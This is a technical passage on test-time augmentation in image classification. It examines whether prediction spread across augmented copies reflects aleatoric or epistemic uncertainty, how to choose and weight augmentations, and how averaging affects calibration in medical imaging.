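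*ValUES* gave a fuller argument for calling this disagreement epistemic. Training usually includes augmented copies with unchanged labels, so a network that has fitted its training set as well as possible gives the same output for every augmented copy of a training image. The mutual information between the transformation and the predicted label is therefore zero for training images. If it is above zero for a new image, that image must differ in some way from the training data. Adding the image to the training set and retraining would bring the value down to zero, so this is uncertainty that more data can remove, which is the definition of epistemic uncertainty.

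The argument assumes that the network fits its training data perfectly and was trained with the same transformations. Real networks often meet neither condition, so some of the spread may come from incomplete training. That part reflects the model rather than the image, and longer training could reduce it.

### A network whose spread is always zero

Built-in symmetry can remove the spread altogether, as a short proof shows. Let $R$ turn a square picture by 90 degrees, so that four turns bring it back to where it started ($R^4$ changes nothing). Take any classifier $f$ and build a new one, $g$, that averages $f$ over the four orientations:

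$$g(x) = \frac{1}{4}\bigl[f(x) + f(Rx) + f(R^2x) + f(R^3x)\bigr]$$

Now give $g$ a picture that someone has already turned once:

$$g(Rx) = \frac{1}{4}\bigl[f(Rx) + f(R^2x) + f(R^3x) + f(R^4x)\bigr]$$

Since $R^4x = x$, the second bracket contains the same four terms as the first in a different order, so $g(Rx) = g(x)$. The same argument applies to the other two rotations. The outputs of $g$ on the four rotated copies are therefore identical, so their standard deviation, mutual information and vote entropy are all zero. The proof does not depend on $x$, so it holds for clear images, ambiguous ones and those that $g$ gets wrong. It also works for segmentation if $g$ rotates each mask back to the original orientation before averaging.

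Suppose $f$ gives a mole these probabilities of melanoma in the four orientations:

| Classifier | Outputs on the four rotated copies | Average | Standard deviation | Entropy of average (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Average entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 0.90, 0.30, 0.80, 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| $g$ | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |

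Both rows use the same photograph, so the spread cannot be a property of the photograph alone. This counts against interpreting it as aleatoric uncertainty.

The table also poses a problem for the epistemic reading. *ValUES* treats the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty and the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty. By these definitions, replacing $f$ with $g$ converts 0.29 bits of epistemic uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty and leaves the total at 0.99 bits. But $g$ has learned nothing more than $f$, since it has the same weights and training data, and its prediction is the average of $f$ over the four copies.

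No sensible user would test $g$ with quarter turns, and tilts of 10 degrees might well produce some spread. The size of the spread therefore depends on which transformations the user picks as well as on the network.

### Spread without ambiguity

The converse also happens: a picture that any expert could read can produce a large spread. Consider a very simple classifier for pictures of 100 × 100 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a logit, and a positive logit means "disease". Suppose a clear picture of a diseased patient gets a logit of 2, and every weight is 0.5 or −0.5. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel then shifts the logit by a random amount with standard deviation

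$$0.05 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 2.5$$

About 21% of the noisy copies get a negative logit and therefore the wrong label. A second classifier has weights a tenth as large, arranged so that the clear picture still gets a logit of 2. Its logits have a standard deviation of only 0.25, so its label practically never changes. Light grain would not stop a radiologist from reading the picture, so the spread in the first classifier's logits comes from its large weights.

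Trained networks can also react to harmless changes. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) tested the assumption that a model's average prediction over altered copies of a picture is close to its prediction on the clean picture, and found that it failed systematically on 28 × 28 pixel medical images of bowel tissue, skin lesions and blood cells. Where the assumption fails, the alterations themselves are shifting the predictions.

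The spread caused by added noise can be partly aleatoric. If a lesion is barely visible, a little extra noise may hide it, and even an ideal network would be less sure about the noisy copies. But a brittle network can produce the same spread on a clear lesion, so the spread alone doesn't distinguish the two causes.

### Experiments that tried to separate the two kinds

*ValUES* is the most direct test of the dispute. It criticizes earlier studies for claiming to capture one kind of uncertainty or the other without measuring anything that could settle the question. Wang and colleagues, for example, had only one expert's annotation per test image, so they could not compare their uncertainty maps with expert disagreement.

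To test whether a score captures aleatoric uncertainty, the framework correlates the score's uncertainty map, pixel by pixel, with the disagreement among several annotators. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means the map tends to show more uncertainty where the annotators agree more. To test whether a score captures epistemic uncertainty, the framework uses the AUROC to measure how well the score separates familiar images from a deliberately unfamiliar set.

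The team ran this on data of increasing realism:

- Computer-generated spheres with blurred edges, which three simulated annotators outlined at different sizes. The unfamiliar images changed the objects' shape, shade or position.
- CT crops of 901 lung nodules, each with outlines by four radiologists. In one version the unfamiliar nodules had a faint texture absent from training. In the other the network trained on benign nodules and then met malignant ones.
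- Street scenes from the video game GTA5, with real photographs of German streets as the unfamiliar set. To create ambiguity, the team randomly switched the labels of five classes, such as "car" and "road", a third of the time.

Test-time augmentation used every combination of flips, with and without added noise, giving 16 copies of each three-dimensional image and 4 of each street scene. The table gives results for mutual information, which measures the spread of the predictions, and for the average entropy of the individual predictions, which does not. The AUROC figures use the most uncertain small window in each image.

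| Data | Match with annotators: mutual information | Match with annotators: average entropy | Spotting unfamiliar images: mutual information | Spotting unfamiliar images: average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Lung nodules, new texture | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Lung nodules, malignant | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Street scenes | −0.16 | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.29 |

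On every dataset, mutual information matched the annotators' disagreement less closely than average entropy did, though it should have matched best if the spread measured aleatoric uncertainty. On the spheres and the street scenes, it was far better than average entropy for detecting unfamiliar images and behaved much like the mutual information of an ensemble of five networks, which scored 0.85 and 0.91. *ValUES* concluded that test-time augmentation is best suited to epistemic uncertainty.

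The lung results, the only ones in which real experts disagreed about real images, are much less clear. The spread matched the radiologists' disagreement almost as well as the average entropy did, probably because both were concentrated along the nodules' borders, where the radiologists also differed. On malignant nodules the two scores were equally good at detecting unfamiliar images, and on the new texture the spread was only modestly better than chance. A stochastic segmentation network trained on the annotators' differing outlines reached correlations of 0.55 to 0.64 with their disagreement, well above anything augmentation achieved. So the experiment is good evidence against calling the spread aleatoric, but weaker evidence that it is a clean measure of epistemic uncertainty.

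Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, argue that the random label switching in this design simulates ambiguity poorly, because a few hand-written rules added to the model could reproduce it perfectly. They also warn against applying the entropy split to models with no explicit epistemic part, as *ValUES* did. The split comes from work on models with a distribution over weights, where disagreement between plausible sets of weights reflects what the data have not settled. Test-time augmentation uses only one set of weights. The average entropy and the mutual information still add up to the total entropy, but that does not justify calling them "aleatoric" and "epistemic".

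### Whether any method can separate them

Even methods designed for the purpose have trouble. Christensen and colleagues trained 19 combinations of aleatoric and epistemic techniques on lung nodules, throat tumours and retinal photographs, all with outlines by four or five experts. For each task, theory favours one score. Epistemic scores should be better at spotting unfamiliar images, for instance, and aleatoric ones at predicting expert disagreement. The team summarized how far practice agreed with theory in one number:

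$$\Delta = s\,\frac{\arctan(U_c/U_i) - \pi/4}{\pi/4}$$

Here $U_c$ is the performance of the score that theory favours, $U_i$ is the performance of the other score, and $s$ is 1, or −1 for measures where lower is better. If the favoured score reaches 0.9 and the other 0.6, $\Delta$ is 0.25. If both perform equally, $\Delta$ is 0.

The favoured score performed best for most models and tasks, and ensembles did best overall. But in models with an epistemic component, that component averaged less than a fifth of the aleatoric one, so the total was almost the same as the aleatoric part. Multiplying the epistemic part by a constant before adding the two did not help. Except in ensembles, how well a model detected unfamiliar images also depended on the choice of aleatoric technique, which should have made no difference if the two components were separate. Christensen and colleagues did not test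 augmentation, which they list among the aleatoric methods and name as a next step.

Bigger networks may make the problem worse. *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025), a position paper, cites earlier work in which epistemic estimates sometimes collapsed as models grew, the opposite of what researchers expected. Another position paper, *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), describes experiments in which scores meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty and scores meant to measure epistemic uncertainty were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and also at predicting noise in human annotations.

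Part of the difficulty lies in the definitions. *JUCAL* points out that measuring an additional feature often reduces "irreducible" uncertainty. For example, a city and a forest with the same temperature become easy to tell apart once the network also receives a photograph. Valiuddin, van Sloun and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Probabilistic Image Segmentation*, list augmentation among the aleatoric methods but also cite Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen's observation that the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another. Wang and colleagues' derivation treats the head's angle as random, but the angle would be known if the scanner recorded it.

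Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, avoided some of this by building data for which they knew the right answer. They took real input values from 13 public datasets and generated the outputs themselves, so they could calculate exactly which functions remained plausible after a model had seen its training sample. For a numerical prediction scored by squared error, their epistemic uncertainty is

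$$\text{variance of the plausible answers} + (\text{their mean} - \text{the model's prediction})^2$$

Suppose the plausible ages for a patient average 60 with a variance of 4, and a network predicts 50. The epistemic uncertainty is the variance plus the squared distance from the average, or 4 + 100 = 104. If the network predicts 50 on every augmented copy, the spread of its predictions is zero and misses the much larger second term. Most of the 17 methods that Wizgall and colleagues tested had a similar problem, tracking the variance more closely than the full epistemic uncertainty.

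They also object to judging epistemic scores by how well the scores detect unfamiliar inputs. A score can detect these inputs without correctly estimating epistemic uncertainty, and a perfect estimate can fail to detect them. This weakens the case in *ValUES* for calling a score epistemic because it has a high AUROC.

### A name that fits

The safest description of the score is the sensitivity of a particular model, on a particular input, to a particular set of transformations. Changing the model, the input or the transformations can change the score. MONAI's documentation gives a similar description when it recommends the method for observing a network's dependency on the transforms.

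A user who wants to know whether to rescan the patient or retrain the network therefore needs other evidence. Asking several experts to read the same scan shows how ambiguous it is. For the network, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) suggests asking how much the uncertainty would be expected to fall if the model received particular new data, which is more practical than asking which of the two labels applies. A team can estimate this by retraining with more examples like the uncertain ones and measuring the errors on held-out cases. The spread alone is not enough, since the averaged network $g$ shows that it can fall to zero while the predictions stay the same.

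## Choosing and weighting the augmentations

The spread of the predictions depends on the transformations as well as on the network, so a poor choice of transformations can degrade both the averaged prediction and the uncertainty score.

### What makes a transformation valid

A valid transformation preserves the label and produces copies that resemble the training images. If a transformation changes the correct label, the network may be right to give different outputs for the original and the copy. If the copy is unlike the training images, the network may fail on it even though its prediction for the original was sound.

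Whether an alteration preserves the label depends on the list of labels as well as on the picture. *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues, 2020) tested 30 copies of each photograph, combining two orientations (original and mirrored), five crops (the centre and the four corners) and three zoom levels (none, 4% and 10%). ImageNet gives each photograph one label even when it shows several objects. One picture labelled "palace" contained a dome, which is another ImageNet class, and averaging over the copies changed the prediction to "dome". Similar errors occurred with pictures showing both a piano and a trombone. In general, the crops favoured small objects and objects away from the centre.

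Zooming in makes look-alike species harder to tell apart. Leatherback turtles differ from terrapins partly in size, which an enlarged picture hides. One network classified a close-up of an Egyptian cat's fur as a tabby.

The same crop can help one class and harm another. On Flowers-102, a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flowers, the augmented copies helped most with roses, whose petal texture survives cropping. They did the most harm with bougainvilleas, because a crop can cut out the white stamen that identifies them.

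In pathology, the class of a tissue sample can depend on fine texture, and rotating a small image by 15 degrees smooths that texture through interpolation. Flips and quarter turns need no interpolation, and a slice of tissue has no right way up, so all eight orientations of a square tissue image are valid.

The condition that copies should resemble the training images is harder to turn into a rule. In *Greedy Policy Search* (2020), Molchanov, Lyzhov and colleagues tested an ImageNet network trained with RandAugment, a recipe of strong random distortions. Simple rescaling, cropping and flipping gave better accuracy at test time than RandAugment, so the best training recipe need not be the best test recipe. Shanmugam and colleagues' networks had trained only on flips and crops, yet blurred copies were useful. The only dependable way to check a set of transformations is to test it on labelled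 images held back from training.

### What averaging guarantees

Let $p_n$ be the probability that the network gives to the true label on copy $n$. The log-loss on that copy is $-\log p_n$, so it is small when the network is confident and right. The curve of $-\log p$ is convex, meaning that it bends upwards, and Jensen's inequality then gives

$$-\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n\Bigr) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log p_n$$

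The cross-entropy loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss of the copies. Suppose the model assigns the true label a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.1 on another. The losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20, while the averaged probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69.

The inequality does not guarantee an improvement over the unaltered input. If the network gave the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the original image, its loss was 0.11, and averaging has made the loss more than six times as high.

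*Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning* (2022) points out that developers usually average the losses of an input's altered copies during training but average the probabilities at test time. The average loss is an upper bound on the loss of the averaged prediction, so training on altered copies lowers that bound. If the network never trained on the alterations used at test time, training did not work to lower this bound.

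Kimura (2024), in *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation*, proved the matching result for numerical predictions scored by squared error. The squared error of the average prediction equals the average squared error of the copies' predictions minus the variance across them. Suppose a patient is 60 and the network predicts ages of 58 and 66 from two copies of an X-ray. The squared errors are 4 and 36, which average 20, and the variance is 16. The average prediction, 62, therefore has a squared error of 20 − 16 = 4. So for a given average error, averaging helps more when the copies' predictions disagree more. Kimura also showed that if the copies' errors averaged zero and were uncorrelated, averaging $m$ copies would cut the error to $1/m$ of the average error. Real copies all pass through the same network, so their errors are strongly correlated and the gain is much smaller.

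In one case, averaging is guaranteed not to raise the expected log-loss relative to the original image. Tissue samples land on the slide in any orientation, so a reoriented image is as likely to occur as the original. The expected loss is therefore the same for each of the eight orientations, and by Jensen's inequality, averaging the predictions over all eight cannot raise it.

Even this doesn't protect accuracy on a particular image, because one copy that is badly wrong can outweigh two that are narrowly right.

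### When averaging made medical classifiers worse

*I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, published in April 2026, tested four networks on three sets of medical images from the MedMNIST benchmark: colon tissue (PathMNIST), skin lesions (DermaMNIST) and blood cells (BloodMNIST). It averaged predictions over 50 augmented copies of each image, made with flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees, crops, colour changes and blur, and compared the result with a single prediction on the original. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

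| Network | PathMNIST | DermaMNIST | BloodMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −5.3 | −0.5 | −7.7 |
| Two-layer network | −0.6 | −0.1 | −8.8 |
| Small convolutional network | −28.6 | −2.4 | −14.8 |
| ResNet-18 | −31.6 | +1.6 | −10.0 |

Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 cases. ResNet-18, a widely used image network, went from 87.0% to 55.4% on PathMNIST.

In the paper's curves, ResNet-18 lost about 43 points on PathMNIST when a single altered copy replaced the original, and adding more copies recovered part of the loss. The abstract instead describes the damage as growing with the number of copies. As Jensen's inequality would lead us to expect, averaging improved on the typical altered copy, but the altered copies were so much worse than the original that the average still fell short of it. Adding copies reduces random variation, but it can't remove an error that the transformations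 cause in nearly every copy.

Calibration improved in some cases and worsened in others. ResNet-18's expected calibration error (ECE) on DermaMNIST fell from 0.196 to 0.039, while the small convolutional network's ECE on BloodMNIST rose from 0.011 to 0.136. Averaging conflicting predictions from augmented copies usually lowers confidence, which probably helped ResNet-18 because it was overconfident and hurt the small network because its confidence was already about right.

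The paper attributes most of the loss to batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the signals inside a network using averages recorded during training. The networks had trained on unaltered pictures, so the recorded averages did not suit the altered ones. Re-estimating the averages from altered pictures cut ResNet-18's loss on BloodMNIST with ten copies from 7.2 points to 1.3. On PathMNIST, where the loss was greatest, the same step increased it. Batch normalisation can explain only part of the loss, because logistic regression and the two-layer network don't use it and still lost about 8 points on BloodMNIST.

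Picture size matters too, since rotating these 28 × 28 pictures by 15 degrees moves their corners by about five pixels. The study also trained its networks from scratch. Its results are a strong warning about small pictures and networks that never saw the alterations in training, but they are weak evidence about large scans or networks trained with augmentation.

A follow-up experiment included the original picture in the average. With one altered copy, this cut the small convolutional network's loss on PathMNIST from 37.0 points to 8.6, because the original made up half of the average. The benefit mostly disappeared with ten or more copies, where the original contributes a tenth or less. Giving the original a fixed share of the weight would keep its influence from shrinking as copies are added.

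Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, found the opposite on tissue. They used only the eight exact orientations, with large networks pretrained on millions of pictures. One of their datasets appears to be the full-size original of PathMNIST, since both have nine classes, 100,000 pictures for training and validation, and about 7,200 for testing. Averaging gave small gains on all four of their sets of tissue pictures. On the hardest, with 31 classes, it raised the average accuracy per class by 0.50 points for nine networks specialised in tissue and by 1.98 points for six general-purpose networks. It didn't improve diagnoses for whole slides, which combine thousands of such pictures.

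The two studies differ in resolution, training and transformations, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. Chen and colleagues also found that rotating a picture changed its internal representation about as much in the specialised networks as in the general-purpose ones. The specialised networks' predictions were still more stable, because the pictures lay further from the boundary between classes. A small spread can therefore mean that the network separates the classes well, even if it has not learned to ignore rotation.

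### Learning a weight for each copy

An equal average wastes information if some copies are more reliable than others. Giving confident copies more weight requires no labelled data, but it has not worked well. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared ways of combining the predicted words of models that answer questions about pictures, and simple averaging beat both voting and a scheme that favoured confident copies. When Le and colleagues took the highest probability for each class across copies of a CT scan, the ECE rose from 0.239 to 0.336 on lung clots and from 0.051 to 0.229 on brain bleeds.

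With labelled data, the user can learn the weights. Shanmugam and colleagues found that even when averaging improves accuracy overall, it also spoils some correct predictions. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a little over a third of the labels that changed under the 30-copy policy became wrong. Their remedy, AugTTA, learns one weight $\theta_m$ per transformation. If $z_m(x)$ is the vector of logits for copy $m$, the combined logits are

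$$g(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \theta_m\, z_m(x), \qquad \theta_m \ge 0$$

A second version, ClassTTA, learns a separate weight for each pair of transformation and class, so that crops could influence predictions for roses but not for bougainvilleas. Both versions fit the weights by minimising the log-loss on labelled images, without changing the network.

ClassTTA needs much more data than AugTTA. With 30 copies of each image, it has 3,060 weights for 102 flower classes and 30,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Shanmugam and colleagues would have had to fit the ImageNet weights with about 25 labelled photographs per class. Their procedure for choosing between the two versions consistently selected ClassTTA for the flowers and AugTTA for ImageNet.

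The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the 30-copy policy.

| Dataset and network | Original picture | Equal average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102, MobileNetV2 | 90.28 | 90.47 | 92.62 |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 91.72 | 91.96 | 92.02 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 69.37 | 71.02 | 71.06 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.78 | 76.91 | 76.75 |

On ImageNet, nearly all of the gain came from averaging rather than from the learned weights. The weights were still informative, since every network learned to ignore the copies with a 10% zoom. With a larger set of 128 transformations, AugTTA gave non-zero weights to only 37 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so users could save computation by skipping the other 91. Learning the weights can also lower the score. On CIFAR-100 with the larger set, the learned weights scored 73.18%, compared with 74.37% for the original pictures alone.

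Kimura's theory helps explain why the weights are hard to pin down. For squared error, let $\Gamma_{ij}$ be the average product of the errors on copies $i$ and $j$. The best weights are then

$$w_i = \frac{\sum_j (\Gamma^{-1})_{ij}}{\sum_k \sum_j (\Gamma^{-1})_{kj}}$$

When all the errors are strongly correlated, $\Gamma^{-1}$ is very sensitive to small changes in $\Gamma$. For two copies with $\Gamma_{11} = 1.00$ and $\Gamma_{12} = 0.98$, the first copy gets two thirds of the weight if $\Gamma_{22}$ is 1.02, but only one third if $\Gamma_{22}$ is 0.99. A difference of 0.03 in the measured error could easily be due to chance, so a small labelled set may produce weights that don't suit new images.

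### Greedy policy search

Molchanov and colleagues avoided fitting continuous weights by choosing copies one at a time. Their building block is a sub-policy, a short chain of operations such as a rotation followed by a change of contrast, each with a set strength. The search works as follows:

1. Draw a pool of about 1,000 random sub-policies, including one that changes nothing.
2. Run the network on every labelled validation image under every sub-policy, and store the probabilities.
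3. For each sub-policy in the pool, work out what the averaged predictions would be if it joined the ones already chosen, and compute their calibrated log-likelihood.
4. Keep the sub-policy with the best result, and repeat step 3 until the list has the desired length.

If $\pi_{t-1}$ holds the averaged predictions after $t-1$ choices and $\pi^{s}$ holds those of the new sub-policy $s$, the update is

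$$\pi_t = \frac{t-1}{t}\,\pi_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t}\,\pi^{s}$$

Step 2 takes a lot of compute, around 5.5 million network runs for the CIFAR benchmarks, but the later steps only average stored numbers. A sub-policy can be selected more than once, which gives it more weight.

A small example, without temperature scaling, shows why the search evaluates each candidate in combination with the others. Three sub-policies give these probabilities to the true labels of two validation images.

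| Sub-policy | Image 1 | Image 2 | Log-likelihood alone | Log-likelihood averaged with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.458 | −0.458 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.95 | −0.484 | −0.416 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.52 | −0.471 | −0.464 |

The search picks A first because it is the best alone. It then picks B, the worst alone, because B does well on the image where A is weak.

In *Test-Time Augmentation Meets Variational Bayes*, Kimura and Bondell (2024) tested a digit classifier trained on only 50 examples. Its accuracy was 62.1% on the original pictures and about 47% on pictures rotated by 20 degrees in either direction. Averaging its predictions on the original, both rotations and a noisy copy gave 63.6%, slightly more than any combination without rotations. The standard deviation across repeated trials was 2 to 5 points, so this is only weak evidence that the rotations helped, but it suggests that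 users should not discard a transformation just because it does badly alone.

The scoring rule in step 3 affects how well the search works. Accuracy is too noisy to guide the search because it changes only when a predicted label changes. Plain log-likelihood penalises strong alterations for distorting the confidence, even though temperature scaling could fix that afterwards. For one CIFAR-100 network, a search guided by accuracy reached 81.17% accuracy, compared with 81.89% for plain log-likelihood and 82.21% for calibrated log-likelihood.

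Molchanov and colleagues also tested the chosen policies on versions of the benchmarks with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five strengths. They had searched for the policies using only clean images. The first two rows of the table give accuracy (higher is better), and the last two give error (lower is better). The error for corrupted ImageNet is relative to AlexNet's.

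| Test | One central crop | Random crops and flips | Greedy policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 20 copies | 79.21% | 80.63% | 80.93% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet, 100 copies | 84.06% | 85.53% | 86.38% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100, WideResNet, 100 copies | 30.8% | 28.9% | 26.6% |
| Corrupted ImageNet, ResNet-50, 20 copies | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.673 |

On corrupted ImageNet, ordinary crops and flips did worse than one central crop, and the greedy policy needed ten copies to do better. The test may put cropping at a disadvantage, because the corrupted pictures were already cropped and the experiment used crop sizes meant for full pictures. On corrupted CIFAR-100, a much simpler method that tunes only the overall strength of random distortions did as well as the greedy policy for the WideResNet, with an error of 26.4%.

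The policies carried over well to other networks, but less well to other datasets. In a 2026 retest on CT scans, Le and colleagues found that greedy search lowered the ECE slightly on lung clots, to 0.206, but nearly doubled it on brain bleeds, to 0.100. Their version was weaker than the original because it chose at most three copies and used plain log-likelihood. AugTTA lowered the ECE on both, to 0.159 and 0.043. The best results came from V-ATTA and their own DualTTA, which blend the weighted average with the prediction on the unaltered scan.

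### Choosing copies for each image

A single policy treats every image alike, though a crop that ruins one photograph may be harmless in another. In 2020 Ildoo Kim and colleagues trained a small extra network to predict the main network's loss on each image under each transformation, then used only the transformations with the lowest predicted losses. According to Kimura and Bondell, this gave better results than picking the same number at random. *Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances* (2022) instead learned a distribution over transformations for each image and drew the copies from it, a method that also works with a fixed classifier. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2026) applies the same idea to recommendation systems, where one kind of alteration may not suit every user's history.

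Chen and colleagues ran the network once on each picture, measured the entropy of its prediction, and averaged over the eight orientations only if the entropy was high. This kept most of the gain in accuracy while making copies of only about 13% of the pictures. But it gave no spread of predictions for the other 87%, which include the network's confident mistakes.

### Bayesian weights

Two papers from 2024 derived the weights from Bayesian statistics. Kimura and Bondell model the label as coming from a weighted mixture of normal distributions, one for each transformation. They choose the weights that make the observed labels most probable, using an approximation because the exact calculation is intractable. The method assumes that altered copies scatter normally around the original, which is true of added noise but not of a mirror image.

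The method is intended for datasets with conflicting labels, such as a version of CIFAR-10 in which three people labelled each picture. With six altered copies, learned weights gave 92.9% accuracy on that dataset, compared with 90.9% for equal weights. On photographs of faces, they reduced the average error in estimated age from 7.4 to 6.4 years. These tests on real datasets didn't include a run on the unaltered picture, so they show that learned weights improve on an equal average, but not that using copies is better than using the original picture alone.

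Sherkatghanad, Abdar and colleagues (2024), in *BayTTA*, treat the predictions on the copies as inputs to a logistic regression. Every subset of the copies defines a candidate regression, so an original and six copies allow 127 of them. Each candidate gets a weight proportional to $e^{-\mathrm{BIC}/2}$, where

$$\mathrm{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln L$$

Here $k$ is the number of fitted parameters, $n$ the number of data points and $L$ the likelihood. The first term penalises candidates that use many copies. The final prediction uses the weighted average of the candidates' coefficients. The regression needs labels, so a fair test must fit it on one set of images and score it on another.

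BayTTA worked best at limiting the accuracy lost to harmful augmentations. On chest X-rays, equal averaging cut one network's accuracy from 87.76% to 83.71%, and BayTTA restored it to 87.76%. Gains over the unaltered network were mostly one or two percentage points, and for one network on breast images the accuracy fell from 86.81% to 86.18%. BayTTA's uncertainty figure measures how much accuracy on the whole test set varies across the transformations, so a doctor can't use it to decide which patient's prediction to doubt.

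### Mixing in another picture

These weighting methods all tune the averaged prediction rather than the spread of the predictions. A method that removes the copies on which the network does badly may also remove the disagreement that would have revealed an error. In *Test-Time Mixup Augmentation for Data and Class-Specific Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) designed copies specifically to produce a better uncertainty score, deliberately breaking the rule that copies should preserve the label.

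Mixup blends two pictures pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion. Lee and colleagues mixed each test picture with training pictures whose labels they knew:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\, x_{\text{test}} + (1-\lambda)\, x_{\text{train}}$$

The network had trained on such blends, so its output should contain the training picture's label in proportion $1-\lambda$. Subtracting that share and rescaling leaves an estimate for the test picture:

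$$\hat y_{\text{test}} = \frac{f(x_{\text{mix}}) - (1-\lambda)\, y_{\text{train}}}{\lambda}$$

Suppose a blend is 80% test picture and 20% a known nevus, and the network outputs 0.70 for melanoma and 0.30 for nevus. Subtracting the known nevus's 0.20 from the nevus output leaves 0.70 and 0.10, and dividing both by 0.8 gives 0.875 and 0.125. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the predicted labels over all the blends.

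The formula becomes unstable when $\lambda$ is small. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the test picture is barely visible, and an error of 0.05 in the network's output becomes 0.5. Lee and colleagues drew $\lambda$ from a symmetric distribution, so about half of the blends contain more of the training picture than of the test picture.

They tested the score by discarding the most uncertain images and measuring accuracy on the rest. The table compares the score with ordinary test-time augmentation and Monte Carlo dropout on 193 skin lesion images and 1,000 images from CIFAR-100.

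| Share discarded | Skin: ordinary copies | Skin: dropout | Skin: mixup | CIFAR-100: ordinary copies | CIFAR-100: dropout | CIFAR-100: mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.4% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 71.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| 25% | 92.4% | 91.7% | 89.7% | 79.5% | 88.4% | 84.5% |
| 50% | 96.1% | 91.7% | 100% | 86.0% | 95.6% | 90.6% |
| 95% | 96.1% | 91.7% | 100% | 98.1% | 95.6% | 100% |

Mixup was best when the user discarded half of the skin pictures. With ordinary copies, accuracy stayed at 96.1%, probably because every copy of some misclassified pictures got the same wrong label, leaving their uncertainty at zero. Blending in other pictures altered the copies enough to change some of those predictions. But at 25% discarded, mixup was the worst of the three methods on skin, and on CIFAR-100 dropout was well ahead at both 25% and 50%. The skin result also rests on fewer than 100 remaining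 pictures, and the mixing strength shown was the one that did best on those same pictures.

Mixup also made the probabilities much less well calibrated. On the skin pictures, the ECE was 0.073 for a single run, 0.088 for ordinary copies and 0.220 for mixup, because averaging over the blends made the network underconfident. Mixup also takes a lot of computation, with 210 runs for each skin picture and 1,000 for each CIFAR-100 picture, because it mixes in several pictures from every class.

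## Calibrated probabilities and prediction sets

Mixup left the network underconfident. Ordinary averaging also tends to lower confidence, though usually by less, so its effect on calibration depends on the network's initial confidence.

### Why averaging lowers confidence

The class that wins the average gets the mean of its probabilities over the copies. On each copy, its probability is at most the highest one there, so

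$$\max_k \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_k^{(n)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_k p_k^{(n)}$$

The left side is the confidence of the averaged prediction, and the right side is the average confidence of the separate predictions. Wu and Gales (2021) derived this inequality for ensembles in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, but it holds for any averaged predictions. The two sides are equal only if the same class has the highest probability on every copy. If a network gives melanoma 0.9 on one copy of a photograph and 0.7 on another, both sides are 0.8. If it gives melanoma 0.9 on one copy and 0.3 on the other, where it gives nevus 0.7, the average confidence is still 0.8, but the confidence of the averaged prediction is only 0.6.

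The inequality doesn't involve the prediction on the original picture, so averaging can still raise the network's confidence if it was unsure about the original and confident on the copies. This is less common, because altered pictures are rarely easier to recognise than the original.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, worked out the size of the effect for two classes. They subtract the average of $p(1-p)$ from the Brier score. The result, which they call DC, is positive for an overconfident model, zero for a calibrated one and negative for an underconfident one. With equal weights, their formula becomes

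$$\mathrm{DC}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{DC}(p^{(n)}) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\sigma^2(x)\bigr]$$

where $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation across the copies of input $x$. The shift towards underconfidence is therefore twice the average squared spread, and a network that gives the same output on every copy doesn't shift at all.

A small example shows when this helps. Suppose half of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a network classifies 80% of both the original and the mirrored images correctly, with independent mistakes on the two versions. The two answers then agree for 680 patients and are right for 640 of them, or 94%. For the other 320 patients, the average probability is 0.5 and a randomly picked label is right half the time, so overall accuracy is still 80%. The table shows what averaging does to three networks that make the same mistakes but differ in confidence.

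| Outputs of the network | Confidence, one run | ECE, one run | Mean confidence, averaged | ECE, averaged |
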